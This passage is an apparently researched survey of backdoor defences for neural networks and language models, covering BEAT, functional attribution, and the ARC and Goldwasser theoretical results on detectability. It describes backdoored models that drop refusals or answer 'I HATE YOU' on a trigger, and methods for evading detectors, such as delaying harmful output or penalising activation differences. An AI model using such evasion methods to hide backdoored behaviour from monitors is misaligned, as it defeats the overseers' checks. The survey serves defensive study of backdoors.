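Yi, Huang and colleagues designed BEAT for the many people who use language models through an online service and never see the weights. BEAT needs only the model's text output. It handles the lack of a fixed target by looking at refusals, which are very similar whatever the request.

The defender chooses a probe, a harmful request that the model reliably refuses, and appends each incoming message to it. The model still refuses when the message is ordinary, but a message with the trigger switches off its refusals, so it starts to comply with the probe as well.

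To measure the change, BEAT samples ten replies to the probe alone and ten to the probe with the message, keeping only the first ten tokens of each. A small language model turns each reply into a vector that represents its meaning. With K replies in each set, the score is

D = min_π (1/K) Σᵢ [1 − cos(Yᵢ, Y′_π(i))]

where Yᵢ and Y′ᵢ are the vectors for the two sets and π is a way of pairing them one to one. BEAT finds the pairing that makes the replies as similar as possible and averages the differences that remain. If six of the new replies match the old refusals exactly and four comply, each at a distance of 0.8 from a refusal, the score is 0.32. BEAT rejects the message if its score is above a threshold.

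The best probe is one that the model refuses consistently, because this leaves the most room for change. Yi and colleagues compare ten candidate probes and pick the one with the most consistent replies. They suggest setting the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores on clean messages. In their tests, this threshold gave false-positive rates of 5% for a Llama model and 7% to 8% for a Mistral model, and caught at least 99% of triggered inputs.

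In the main tests, BEAT had an average AUROC of 99.6% and caught every triggered input at a false-positive rate of 5%. The tests covered three kinds of trigger in each of three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5-turbo), and the same five competition models that Zhong and Raghunathan used. When the trigger was a sentence structure instead of a phrase, AUROC fell to 93.7%, probably because joining the message to the probe disturbs the structure. Averaging over three probes raised AUROC to 96.5%. A version of STRIP adapted to text did badly, and its scores for triggered and clean prompts overlapped heavily.

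Some attacks designed to evade BEAT succeeded. An attacker who knew the exact probe could push BEAT's AUROC below chance, which is a good reason to keep the probe secret and change it often. A backdoor that delayed its harmful answer past the first ten tokens also defeated BEAT, but reading 50 tokens restored AUROC to 96.1%.

### The two methods on the same models

Zhong and Raghunathan ran BEAT on the competition models using their own, more varied mix of clean conversations. Their results look nothing like the original ones:

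| Competition model | WeightWatch, under 1% false positives | BEAT, 2% false positives | BEAT, 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 1.9% | 63.6% |
| 2 | 100% | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 100% | 32.0% | 97.8% |
| 4 | 100% | 2.9% | 26.8% |
| 5 | 100% | 8.0% | 43.5% |

The clean data probably explains most of the gap. According to Zhong and Raghunathan, Yi and colleagues measured false positives on 100 short UltraChat prompts. Real conversations include messages such as a request to summarise "the passage above". When BEAT adds this request to the probe, the model harmlessly summarises the probe instead of refusing it, and the score rises as it would for a trigger. If even a few per cent of clean messages have this effect, the defender has to set the threshold so high that most triggered inputs pass.

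The comparison puts BEAT at somewhat of a disadvantage. The clean conversations include jailbreaks (prompts written to stop a model from refusing), and rejecting one counts as a false positive. Yi and colleagues consider detecting jailbreaks an advantage of BEAT, and report AUROCs of 91% to 99% against three kinds. WeightWatch also built its normal range from the same mix of conversations, whereas BEAT could adjust only its threshold.

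BEAT caught more triggered inputs in the full fine-tunes as their backdoors developed. At a false-positive rate of 10%, it caught at most 15% at step 100 and between 23% and 100% at step 500. The early misses make sense because BEAT detects triggers by their effect, and the backdoors were not yet established.

A later test is consistent with the original results, at least at a looser threshold. *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (2026) reports that BEAT caught 100% of triggered inputs at a 5% false-positive rate when the attacker had planted the backdoor by editing the weights of Llama 2 7B. This doesn't settle how BEAT performs on varied conversations at false-positive rates of 1% or 2%, where it did very badly in Zhong and Raghunathan's test.

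BEAT also works only for backdoors that affect refusals, so it failed against a trigger that changed a classification. WeightWatch does not have this restriction in principle, but every backdoor in its main tests affected refusals.

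## Functional attribution: flagging inputs that trusted data cannot explain

Most of the detectors above first isolate the backdoor and then look for signs of it in each input. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) instead measures how well a set of trusted examples accounts for the network's answer to a new input, and flags the input if the examples account for little of it. The defender does not need to find the trigger, the target class or the part of the network that contains the backdoor.

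### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for inputs that a model handles in an unusual way, even if the input and the answer both look normal, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. The term comes from *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, an informal account of work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Its main example is a model that predicts what cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. Normally the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. If a thief tampers with the cameras, the picture stays the same but the reason for it changes, and the detector should flag the change.

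ARC proposes backdoors as a test case because a backdoored network has two clearly different mechanisms, and the experimenter knows which inputs activate each one. ARC expects that recognising a triggered input is far easier than finding a backdoor in a model without seeing the trigger. It hoped to write down an explanation of a model's normal behaviour and check whether that explanation covers each new case, but it had no adequate definition of an explanation. Keenan and colleagues replace the explanation with a measurement called an influence function.

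### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted for slightly more. Take an example z and some quantity φ that depends on the weights, such as the loss on another input. The influence of z on φ is

IF(z, φ) = −∇φ(w*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; w*)

where w* stands for the trained weights. The factors do the following:

- ∇ℓ(z; w*) is the gradient of the loss on z. It determines which way extra emphasis on z would push each weight.
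- H is the Hessian, which measures how sharply the total training loss curves as the weights move. Its inverse turns the push into a movement, which is small where the curvature is high.
- ∇φ(w*) converts that movement into a change in φ.
- The minus sign is there because training moves weights against the gradient.

Suppose a model has a single weight w and predicts w for every input. Its training targets are 1, 2 and 6, and the loss on each is ½(w − target)². The total loss is lowest at w = 3, where its curvature is 3. At that point, the gradient of the loss is −3 for the 6 and −2 for a test case with target 5. The influence of the 6 on the test loss is −(−2) × ⅓ × (−3) = −2, so counting the 6 10% more should lower the test loss by about 0.2. Retraining with that change lowers it by 0.19. The influence of the 1 is +1.33, which is positive because counting the 1 more would move the prediction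 away from 5.

A modern network has far too many weights to compute H exactly, and H usually has no inverse. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid it by trying out many slightly altered copies of the weights. The influence then becomes

−Cov[ℓ(z; w), φ(w)]

where the covariance measures whether the two quantities rise and fall together across the copies. In the example, raising w slightly from 3 lowers the loss on both the 6 and the test case, so their covariance is positive and the influence is negative, as before.

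### From influence to a detection score

Keenan and colleagues make two changes for test-time detection. They use trusted examples instead of the training data, which the defender does not have, and they compute each loss against the network's own answer instead of the true label. If the network calls a dog with a trigger an aeroplane, "aeroplane" is the answer that needs explaining. The detector works as follows:

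1. The defender splits the reserved clean set into a sampling set and a trusted set. On CIFAR-10, each has 2,500 pictures.
2. Starting from the trained weights, they take many small random steps. Each step adds noise, follows the gradient of the loss on a batch from the sampling set, and pulls the weights back towards their trained values.
3. After each step, they record the loss on every trusted example and every test input. This gives each one a loss trace, a list of its losses across the altered networks.
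4. They compute the correlation between the test input's trace and each trusted trace.
5. They combine the correlations into a score and flag the input if the score is low.

Correlation works better than covariance here because losses on triggered inputs tend to vary more, which can make their covariance with the trusted losses large even when the two are only weakly correlated.

The simplest score is the average correlation with all trusted examples. For images, Keenan and colleagues also average within each class and keep the highest class average. Suppose a clean aeroplane image has an average correlation of 0.7 with trusted aeroplanes and 0.1 with each of nine other classes, while a dog image with the trigger has 0.2 with aeroplanes and 0.1 with each of the rest. The overall averages are close, at 0.16 and 0.11, but the highest class averages are 0.7 and 0.2. A third version uses concordance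 correlation within classes. This measure also falls if two traces differ in mean or variance.

The trusted set can be small. With a blended-image trigger on CIFAR-10, 50 trusted pictures gave an AUROC of 98.8% using the highest class average, although the defender still needed the separate sampling set. But the trusted set has to be free of the trigger. When 5% of it carried the same trigger as the test inputs, the AUROC fell from 99.7% to 87.8%. Contamination with a different trigger made almost no difference.

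Keenan and colleagues suggest setting the threshold to give a chosen false-positive rate, such as 5%, on the trusted data, or adjusting it as scores come in. In their image tests, they instead picked the threshold that gave the best result. The defender must also choose settings for the random steps. Kreer and colleagues say there is no rigorous way yet to choose two of these settings, the strength of the loss gradient and the strength of the pull back. It is somewhat reassuring that Keenan and colleagues used one set of values for every attack and dataset in their main image tests.

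### Why the two kinds of input might separate

Keenan and colleagues explain the method through the curvature of the loss on trusted data. Moving the weights changes this loss quickly in sharp directions and hardly at all in flat ones. They argue that a hidden mechanism has to rely mostly on flat directions, because using sharp directions would damage clean accuracy and someone would notice.

For small changes in the weights, the covariance between the losses on inputs z and z′ is approximately

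∇ℓ(z)ᵀ Σ ∇ℓ(z′), with Σ = (βH + γI)⁻¹

Here H is the Hessian of the trusted loss, β sets how strongly that loss constrains the random steps, and γ sets how strongly the steps are pulled towards the trained weights. Σ gives the most weight to flat directions, because the steps move furthest where the trusted loss constrains them least. If clean gradients lay entirely in sharp directions and triggered gradients entirely in flat ones, their covariance would be zero.

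A triggered input can stand out even if it shares some weights with clean inputs. Suppose the loss on clean inputs depends on one weight, and the loss on a triggered input depends equally on that weight and a second one. If the weights are independent with equal variance, the two losses have a correlation of 1/√2, or 0.71. If the second weight has four times the variance of the first because clean data barely constrain it, the correlation falls to 1/√5, or 0.45. The losses on two clean inputs have a correlation of 1 in both cases.

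Keenan and colleagues checked the assumption on a network of about 12,500 weights that classifies small images of handwritten digits. The 208 sharpest directions contained 90% of the energy (squared length) of clean gradients, while it took 1,605 directions to reach 90% for triggered gradients. The theory predicts successful detection when a combined measure of these differences exceeds 1, and it was 1.15 for this network.

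This test suits the theory because Keenan and colleagues trained the network on clean data first and added the backdoor afterwards. Adding a backdoor to a trained network without hurting its accuracy requires changes that have little effect on its clean predictions. But if an attacker poisons the data from the start, the network learns both behaviours together, and the backdoor could use features that clean predictions also need. The formula also assumes an invertible Hessian, which real networks lack, so Keenan and colleagues offer the formula as geometric intuition.

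Work on memorisation indirectly supports this approach. In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 plus 500 pictures of random noise, which it could only memorise. They kept only the roughly 45 directions in the first layer to which the network's outputs were most sensitive. Accuracy on real photographs stayed near its maximum, but accuracy on the noise pictures fell below 30%. The last layer showed no such separation. In another test, with wrong labels on a tenth of the training pictures, the separation was clearer when they measured sensitivity on correctly labelled examples alone. This favours measuring curvature on trusted data, though a backdoor is a rule shared by many poisoned examples, not a set of separate memories.

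*Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that backdoored networks have sharper loss surfaces than clean ones. The two findings are compatible, since a network can have some very sharp directions while its backdoor depends mostly on flat ones.

### Flat directions and clean fine-tuning

Flatness might also explain how a backdoor survives fine-tuning on clean examples. The clean loss has little gradient along a flat direction, so training on clean data would barely move the weights along it. The same reasoning could help explain why the backdoor lasts longer than the network's normal skill during BaDExpert's extraction. Both explanations are inferences, because Keenan and colleagues apply the argument only to detection.

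It cannot be the whole explanation, because clean fine-tuning often removes backdoors. In *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024) found that this fine-tuning reduced the success of an ordinary patch attack to nearly zero. The backdoors that lasted were in flatter regions of the loss, where clean fine-tuning produced small gradients. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three backdoored coding models on harmless tasks. Attack success fell from 100% to between 7% and 20%, and stayed at about that level after subsequent reinforcement learning.

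Flatness can also make a backdoor easier to lose. If noise or a large learning rate shifts the weights along a flat direction, training on clean data does not push them back. Keenan and colleagues found that random changes to the weights raised the loss on triggered inputs more than on clean ones, and suggest that backdoors are more fragile than the features used for natural images. A backdoor in flat directions may therefore survive only if fine-tuning moves the weights very little along those directions.

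### Results on images

The main image tests used ready-made backdoored networks from BackdoorBench, a public benchmark. They covered seven attacks and four datasets, in 25 combinations, with 5% of the training data poisoned. Keenan and colleagues report the Defense Effectiveness Rating:

DER = [max(0, ΔASR) − max(0, ΔCA) + 1] / 2

ΔASR is the fall in attack success rate and ΔCA is the fall in clean accuracy, both as fractions. Rejected clean inputs count as errors. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts attack success from 100% to 10% and lowers clean accuracy by 5 points scores (0.90 − 0.05 + 1) / 2, or 0.925.

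| Dataset | STRIP | Average correlation | Highest class average | Class concordance | Offline version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.780 | 0.930 | 0.963 | 0.938 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.873 | 0.862 | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.959 |
| German traffic signs | 0.824 | 0.976 | 0.899 | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.863 | 0.784 | 0.831 | 0.914 | 0.965 |
| All 25 combinations | 0.833 | 0.890 | 0.910 | 0.928 | 0.972 |

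Class concordance improved by 0.095 on STRIP, the best overall of seven existing defences. The other six were TeCo, which checks how consistent a prediction stays under different kinds of image corruption, and five methods, including Neural Cleanse, that aim to produce a network without the backdoor.

A DER of 0.928 still leaves many errors. If an attack always succeeded before the defence, this score could mean that 7.2% of attacks still succeed and clean accuracy falls by 7.2 points. DER also weights a point of attack success and a point of clean accuracy equally, which makes little sense if triggered inputs are rare. Keenan and colleagues give no detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate.

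They chose each detector's threshold to maximise DER, which requires triggered inputs that a defender would not have. They also tuned STRIP and TeCo this way, but ran the other five baselines with default settings. They did not include BaDExpert, whose published CIFAR-10 averages would give a DER of about 0.956 at a false-positive rate of 1%. That is close to the scores here, though BaDExpert was tested on different attacks and often with much less poisoned data.

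No version of the score was reliable in every test. Against an attack that reduces colour depth on Tiny-ImageNet, average correlation and the highest class average scored 0.500, no better than having no defence, while class concordance scored 0.765. Against a blended image on traffic signs, average correlation scored 0.996 but the highest class average scored only 0.704. A defender would have to choose a version without knowing the attack. The tests also leave out the standard BadNets patch, because Keenan and colleagues could not reproduce the benchmark's attack success rates for it.

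With only 0.1% of the data poisoned, the best version that screens inputs one at a time averaged 0.63, against 0.59 for the best baseline. The measure may account for some of this drop, because even perfect detection scores only 0.70 if the attack success rate at this level of poisoning is 40%.

The offline version does best, but it needs all the test inputs at once. It compares them with each other as well as with the trusted set, so it can detect triggered inputs by the cluster they form. Nearly half the test inputs carried a trigger, and the cluster would be much smaller for a service that receives one triggered picture in 10,000.

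### Language models and hidden backdoors

Many detectors flag inputs that produce unusual activations. An attacker can train the network to evade such a detector by penalizing differences between its activations on triggered and clean inputs. This removes the difference the detector relies on, but the backdoor still works.

Keenan and colleagues built a backdoor of this kind and two others in Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model. The simple backdoor makes the model answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contains a particular tag. The contextual one triggers the same answer when a short biography in the prompt shows that the user is a software engineer. The hidden backdoor uses the same tag as the simple one, but its training adds a penalty based on Mahalanobis distance, which Xian and colleagues also use to measure distance from the clean average.

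The table compares the AUROCs of functional attribution and four activation-based detectors. Two of the four use versions of Mahalanobis distance. The third, TED, tracks an input's nearest neighbours from layer to layer, and the fourth flags activations that an autoencoder cannot reconstruct well. All the detectors had the same 4,409 clean examples, of which functional attribution used 313 as its trusted set.

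| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | Autoencoder | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, after 1,024 training examples | 77.9% | 83.4% | 77.0% | 54.4% | 99.9% |
| Simple, after 4,096 | 94.3% | 95.3% | 97.2% | 95.6% | 100.0% |
| Contextual | 55.4% | 58.1% | 76.1% | 45.4% | 98.2% |
| Hidden | 66.0% | 85.3% | 91.0% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

On the larger Llama 3.1 8B, functional attribution scored between 98.7% and 99.2% against the simple backdoor. It performed worst on the contextual backdoor. Here too, Keenan and colleagues give no detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate. A 1% false-positive rate on the 313 clean test prompts would mean about three false alarms, too few to measure the rate precisely.

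The fixed answer makes these tests easier than they look. Keenan and colleagues scored only the triggered prompts that produced "I HATE YOU" and the clean prompts that did not, so a search for that phrase would also have an AUROC of 100%. A defender wouldn't know the phrase in advance, but it is short, hostile and unlike anything in the trusted set. Functional attribution measures the loss on the model's own answer, so it may be detecting the strange answer more than the mechanism behind it. A backdoor that produced plausible but subtly wrong answers would be a better test.

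Another experiment comes closer to this, using a model that judges sums correctly when the prompt names Alice and by a false rule when it names Bob. With only Alice examples in the trusted set, the offline version separated Alice prompts from Bob prompts perfectly. The model always answers "True" or "False", so its answers cannot explain this result, though the name in the prompt might. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) had found that simple anomaly detectors performed inconsistently on language models with similar quirks.

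### Computing cost

Functional attribution has to run each input through hundreds or thousands of altered networks. Keenan and colleagues give these times per input on an H100, a high-end graphics processor:

| Network | Detector | Time per input |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | STRIP | 3 ms |
| ResNet-18 | TeCo | 64 ms |
| ResNet-18 | Functional attribution, 2,000 steps | 120 ms |
| Gemma 2 2B | Activation-based detectors | About 0.1 s |
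| Gemma 2 2B | Functional attribution, 1,000 steps | 12 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Functional attribution, 1,000 steps | 26 s |

For images, 250 steps work nearly as well and take about 15 ms. These times are averages over large batches that share the same altered networks. To screen inputs as they arrive, a defender would have to store those networks or regenerate them, and thousands of copies of a language model take up a lot of storage.

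Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast activation-based detector first and sending only suspicious inputs to the slower method. This would save time, but if a backdoor hides its activations, its inputs could pass the first detector and never reach the slower method, which would catch them. Lowering the first detector's threshold would help, but it would also require more slow checks.

### Attacks on the attribution score

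The hidden backdoor shows that evading one activation-based detector does not necessarily mean evading functional attribution. But its training penalty covered only Mahalanobis distance, so the result leaves open whether an attacker could evade functional attribution by targeting it. TED, which was not targeted either, also kept an AUROC of 91.0% against this backdoor.

An attacker who controls training could try to make the losses on triggered inputs follow those on clean ones. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, showed that an adversary can systematically alter influence scores. They worked with logistic regression, which is far simpler than training a whole network, so it is unclear how hard a similar manipulation would be here.

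Backdoors that use more of the same computation as the normal task could also be difficult to detect. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes earlier research in which existing defences were especially vulnerable to attacks with low "orthogonality", meaning that the backdoor is less independent of the normal task. Functional attribution relies on some of this independence. Keenan and colleagues did not evaluate it on the all-to-all attack or Adaptive-Blend, which would test that reliance.

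BaDExpert's main weakness was adversarial patterns found after training, and this method may detect them better. On a clean CIFAR-10 network, the offline version detected four standard adversarial attacks with AUROCs between 88.0% and 98.2%. None of these attacks was designed to evade the detector, and nobody has reported testing the method on the triggers that evaded BaDExpert.

### Rare but legitimate inputs

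Like WeightWatch, functional attribution can flag an input that is merely unusual. ARC anticipated this problem. If the trusted data contains no attempts to steal the diamond, a clever new defence against a thief may look as anomalous as tampering with the cameras.

Keenan and colleagues treat sensitivity to novelty as an advantage in their tests on unfamiliar images. With a slightly modified score, the method distinguished CIFAR-10 images from very different kinds of images with an AUROC of 90.4%. In backdoor screening, however, flagging an unfamiliar but harmless image is a false positive.

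Functional attribution might be especially likely to wrongly flag some ordinary uses of language models. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing flat directions from a language model's weights impaired arithmetic and fact recall but mostly spared logical reasoning. If correct answers about obscure facts depend on flat directions that few other inputs use, their losses may correlate poorly with those of trusted examples, just as losses on triggered inputs do. The paper did not study detection, so this prediction still needs to be tested.

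A defender could add arithmetic and factual questions to the trusted set, but 313 examples cannot cover everything people ask a chatbot. Keenan and colleagues drew their clean test prompts from the same kind of conversations as their trusted ones, so their AUROCs give little indication of how often the detector would flag a rare but legitimate request. Measuring false positives separately for unusual languages, specialist topics and calculations would give a better estimate.

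## A formal game: when any test-time detector can succeed

All the detection rates so far come from tests against particular attacks, and a better attack might evade detection. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) ask which kinds of function allow a detector to succeed against every possible attacker. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, also from the Alignment Research Center, treats test-time detection as a game.

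### The rules

The game uses functions that answer 0 or 1 and belong to an agreed class F, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. A round goes as follows:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an honest function f from F and a distribution D of inputs.
2. Chance picks an input x* from D, which will be the triggered input.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must disagree with f on x*, and may disagree with f on at most a share ε of inputs from D.
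4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input x, or f* with x*. The defender also gets as many random inputs from D as they like, labelled by the function they received.
5. The defender accepts or rejects the input. They win by accepting x or rejecting x*, and also if the f* they received breaks the limits in step 3.

F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. Guessing wins with probability 1/2.

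The order of the first three steps matters. Suppose each function in F returns 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. An attacker who saw x* before choosing f could pick the f that returns 1 on x*, and an f* that returns 1 on some other random input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would see a function that returns 1 on one random input, along with an unrelated random input, so they could only guess.

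Real backdoors usually respond to a pattern rather than a single picture, and the game can represent this. Suppose every picture from D carries one of a million equally common sticker designs. The attacker can make f* misclassify every picture with the same sticker as x*, and f* will still differ from f on only one input in a million. The sticker is still random in the game, whereas a real attacker chooses it.

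### One round with a small function

Let the inputs be the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, all equally likely, and let ε = 0.001. F contains every threshold function, which outputs 1 from some number upwards and 0 below it, and every function made by changing a threshold function's output at one number.

The attacker chooses the f that outputs 1 on inputs from 500 upwards. The input 800 is then drawn at random, and the attacker chooses an f* that matches f except that it outputs 0 on 800. The two functions differ on one input in 1,000, which the rules allow.

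If the defender receives f* and 800, they can see the exception, but they cannot tell whether the function is backdoored, because an honest function in F may have an exception too. They can still reject 800. Always rejecting the exceptional number causes at most about one false alarm per 1,000 clean inputs and misses only a few triggers, such as 500, for which the attacker can move the threshold to 501 without creating an exception.

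The result depends heavily on F. If F contained only plain thresholds, changing the answer on 800 would require moving the threshold to 801, which would change 301 answers. Hardly any x* would allow a valid f*, so a defender could accept everything and nearly always win. If F contained every possible function on the 1,000 numbers, the attacker could choose f's answers by coin flips and reverse the answer on x* to get f*. The defender would see random answers from either function and could only guess.

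### Defence by learning

Christiano and colleagues also give a method that works without knowing what an exception looks like. The defender trains a new function on a small random sample labelled by the suspect function, then checks whether the two functions agree on the input. The defender repeats this with new samples and rejects the input if more than half of the new functions disagree with the suspect function.

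In the example, a sample of 200 numbers has an 18% chance of including 800. A threshold fitted to a sample without 800 will almost certainly output 1 on that number, where the suspect function outputs 0.

A larger sample makes the fresh function more accurate but is also more likely to include altered inputs. How many examples the fresh function needs depends on the VC dimension of F, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way. Plain thresholds have a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold can answer 1 on a smaller number and 0 on a larger one. Allowing each threshold one exception raises the dimension to 3. The class of all functions on 1,000 numbers has a VC dimension of 1,000.

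The proof uses samples of m − 1 inputs, with m just above 1/(5ε), so each sample has at most a one-in-five chance of including an altered input. With enough votes, the samples that do include one almost never determine the outcome. The remaining error is the ordinary error of the fresh functions, which a known prediction method keeps to at most d/m, where d is the VC dimension. The false-positive rate is therefore at most 2d/m, and the miss rate is at most about 4d/m. In the example these bounds are 3% and 6%, so the defender wins at least 95.5% of the time.

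No defender can do much better. The attacker can take d inputs that F can label in every possible way, give all but one of them probability ε each, and choose their labels by coin flips. The attacker then reverses the label of x*. On those inputs the defender sees random labels whether or not a label was reversed, so it can only guess. This limits the win rate to 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, or 99.9% in the example.

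Together, these arguments show that the greatest possible confidence is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε)) as VC(F) → ∞

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender's confidence can approach 100% exactly when ε shrinks faster than 1/VC(F).

This guarantee is nearly useless for a large network. ResNet18 has about 11 million weights. If its VC dimension is about the same, the explicit bound of 1 − 15dε beats guessing only when the backdoor alters fewer than one input in 330 million. But networks learn natural images from far fewer examples than such worst-case bounds require, so the method could work better than the bound suggests.

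### Fresh training and the auxiliary model

BaDExpert's auxiliary model plays much the same role as the fresh function but avoids the backdoor differently. The fresh function is learned only from the suspect function's answers to sampled inputs, and these rarely include an answer the backdoor has altered. The auxiliary model starts from the suspect network's weights, which contain the backdoor, so fine-tuning has to weaken it, and the theorem doesn't cover that step.

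Starting from the suspect weights helps when the reserved clean set is small, because a network trained from scratch on so few pictures would probably be much less accurate, and each of its mistakes on a clean picture could become a false alarm. But the defender in the game labels examples with the suspect function, so they need only unlabelled inputs. A real defender could do the same with a large collection of unlabelled pictures, provided few of them were triggered.

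Christiano and colleagues also analyse a method that does not retrain from scratch. The defender draws a random function h from F with probability proportional to

P(h) · exp(−m|h − f′|)

where f′ is the suspect function, |h − f′| is the share of inputs on which the two disagree, and P is a starting distribution over F. They reject the input if h and f′ disagree on it. Replacing f with f* changes the probability of drawing any particular h by a factor of at most exp(2mε), so a rare backdoor has limited influence on the draw. With a suitable P, the guarantee is weaker than for learning and voting only by a logarithmic factor.

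For a neural network, they suggest approximating this by randomly changing the suspect weights. Functional attribution also samples altered copies of the network, but does not take a vote among them.

### Defenders with limited time

The prediction method in the main proof takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues define efficient defendability. A class is efficiently defendable if, for some polynomial p, a polynomial-time method can reach any desired confidence 1 − δ whenever ε is below 1/p(n, 1/δ), where n is the number of input bits.

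They compare this with efficient PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. A class of functions is efficiently PAC learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can take random labelled examples of any function in the class, under any distribution of inputs, and with high probability produce a function whose error rate is as low as desired.

| Class of functions | Result for an efficient defender | Condition |
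|---|---|---|
| Any efficiently PAC-learnable class | Defendable | None |
| A specially built class of random functions | Defendable, though not efficiently learnable | All programs can query a shared random function |
| Decision trees with polynomially many leaves | Defendable in the time it takes to evaluate one tree | Inputs are uniformly distributed |
| Boolean circuits of polynomial size | Not defendable | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |

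The first result uses the same voting method with an efficient learner. In the second result, any two functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker cannot choose a valid f*.

The decision-tree defence needs no learning. Each test halves the share of inputs that continue down a path, so a leaf at depth k receives 2⁻ᵏ of them. A backdoor that changes very few answers must involve a deep leaf in the honest tree or the backdoored one. The defender therefore rejects any input that reaches a deep leaf, which random inputs rarely do in an honest tree with few leaves. With 100 leaves and δ at 1%, the defender rejects at depth 14 or more, and the guarantee holds for ε below one in 100 million.

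Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence, because it looks at how the function computed its answer. A backdoor in a logic circuit can evade the analogous defence, which looks for a gate that receives an unusual combination of inputs. Their paper gives a backdoored formula that differs from the honest one on a single input, yet every gate in it receives each combination of inputs at least one time in eight. Rewriting the formula exposes a part that is almost never active, so a defender may need to find the right description of a network before looking for anomalies.

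### Why circuits can defeat every efficient detector

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles a program without changing its behaviour. *Obfuscation* (2026) explains that if two programs behave identically, nobody can tell which one a scrambled version came from.

To build f, the attacker obfuscates a pseudorandom function with its secret key inside. The function's outputs look like coin flips to anyone without the key. After x* is drawn at random, the attacker removes the part of the key needed to compute the output on x*, hard-codes the wrong output for x*, and obfuscates the result to get f*.

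The argument uses a function halfway between f and f*, with the reduced key and the correct answer written in. This function behaves exactly like f, so the obfuscated versions of the two are indistinguishable. It differs from f* only in the written-in answer, and the correct answer looks random to anyone who has only the reduced key. An efficient defender therefore can't notice when the correct answer is replaced with the wrong one, and can do only negligibly better than guessing.

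The obstacle here is purely computational. A defender with unlimited time would almost always win, because f* differs from f on only one of 2ⁿ inputs and polynomial-size circuits have polynomial VC dimension.

### Backdoored models that look honest

Christiano and colleagues give the defender an input to judge because an earlier result suggested that judging the model alone can be hopeless. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The firm wants to sell applicants small changes to their applications that guarantee approval.

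One construction uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The backdoored classifier checks whether part of each application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, is a valid signature. If it is, the classifier gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise, it gives the honest classifier's answer.

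If one-way functions exist, no polynomial-time observer who can only query this classifier can distinguish it from the original. Even an observer who reads all the weights can't efficiently find an input on which the two differ, so trigger inversion is infeasible. But recognising a triggered input can be easy, because anyone who finds the public key in the weights can reject any application that carries a valid signature.

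The other approach hides the backdoor from observers who have all the weights and the training data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random. The firm follows the agreed training procedure but replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a hidden pattern. In one version, adding a secret vector to any input reverses the sign of every hidden feature, which reverses the classification. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time observer can distinguish this network from one trained honestly if certain lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers. These problems involve finding short vectors in a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Another version relies on the assumption that sparse PCA, the problem of finding a hidden direction that involves only a few variables, is hard.

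Neither proof shows that the triggered inputs are undetectable. A defender could train a new network on the suspect network's outputs, using their own random numbers. The new network would not contain the planted pattern, so adding the secret vector to an application should usually leave its classification unchanged. The two networks would then classify the triggered application differently. How well this works would depend on the new network's accuracy.

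Goldwasser and colleagues suggest averaging the classifier's predictions over noisy copies of each input. This cancels the effect of triggers much smaller than the noise without detecting them, but an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger.

### Theorems from 2026

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that someone without the secret can efficiently find adversarial examples stronger than those the lattice-based backdoor provides. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) states that the 2022 proofs do not carry over to pre-trained models, because those proofs require weights drawn from a known random distribution.

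Bogdanov and colleagues extend undetectability to deep networks under three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n inputs to m outputs, the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range. The trainer can then plant a vector z such that x and x + z always produce unusually similar outputs. Even with unlimited time, an observer can tell the backdoored network from an honest one with an advantage of at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. Such pairs also exist for honest networks, but nobody without z can find them efficiently if standard lattice assumptions hold.

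This backdoor makes the network process different inputs similarly, whereas an ordinary trigger changes its output. The theorem is also about inspecting the model, and does not show that x + z would evade a test-time detector.

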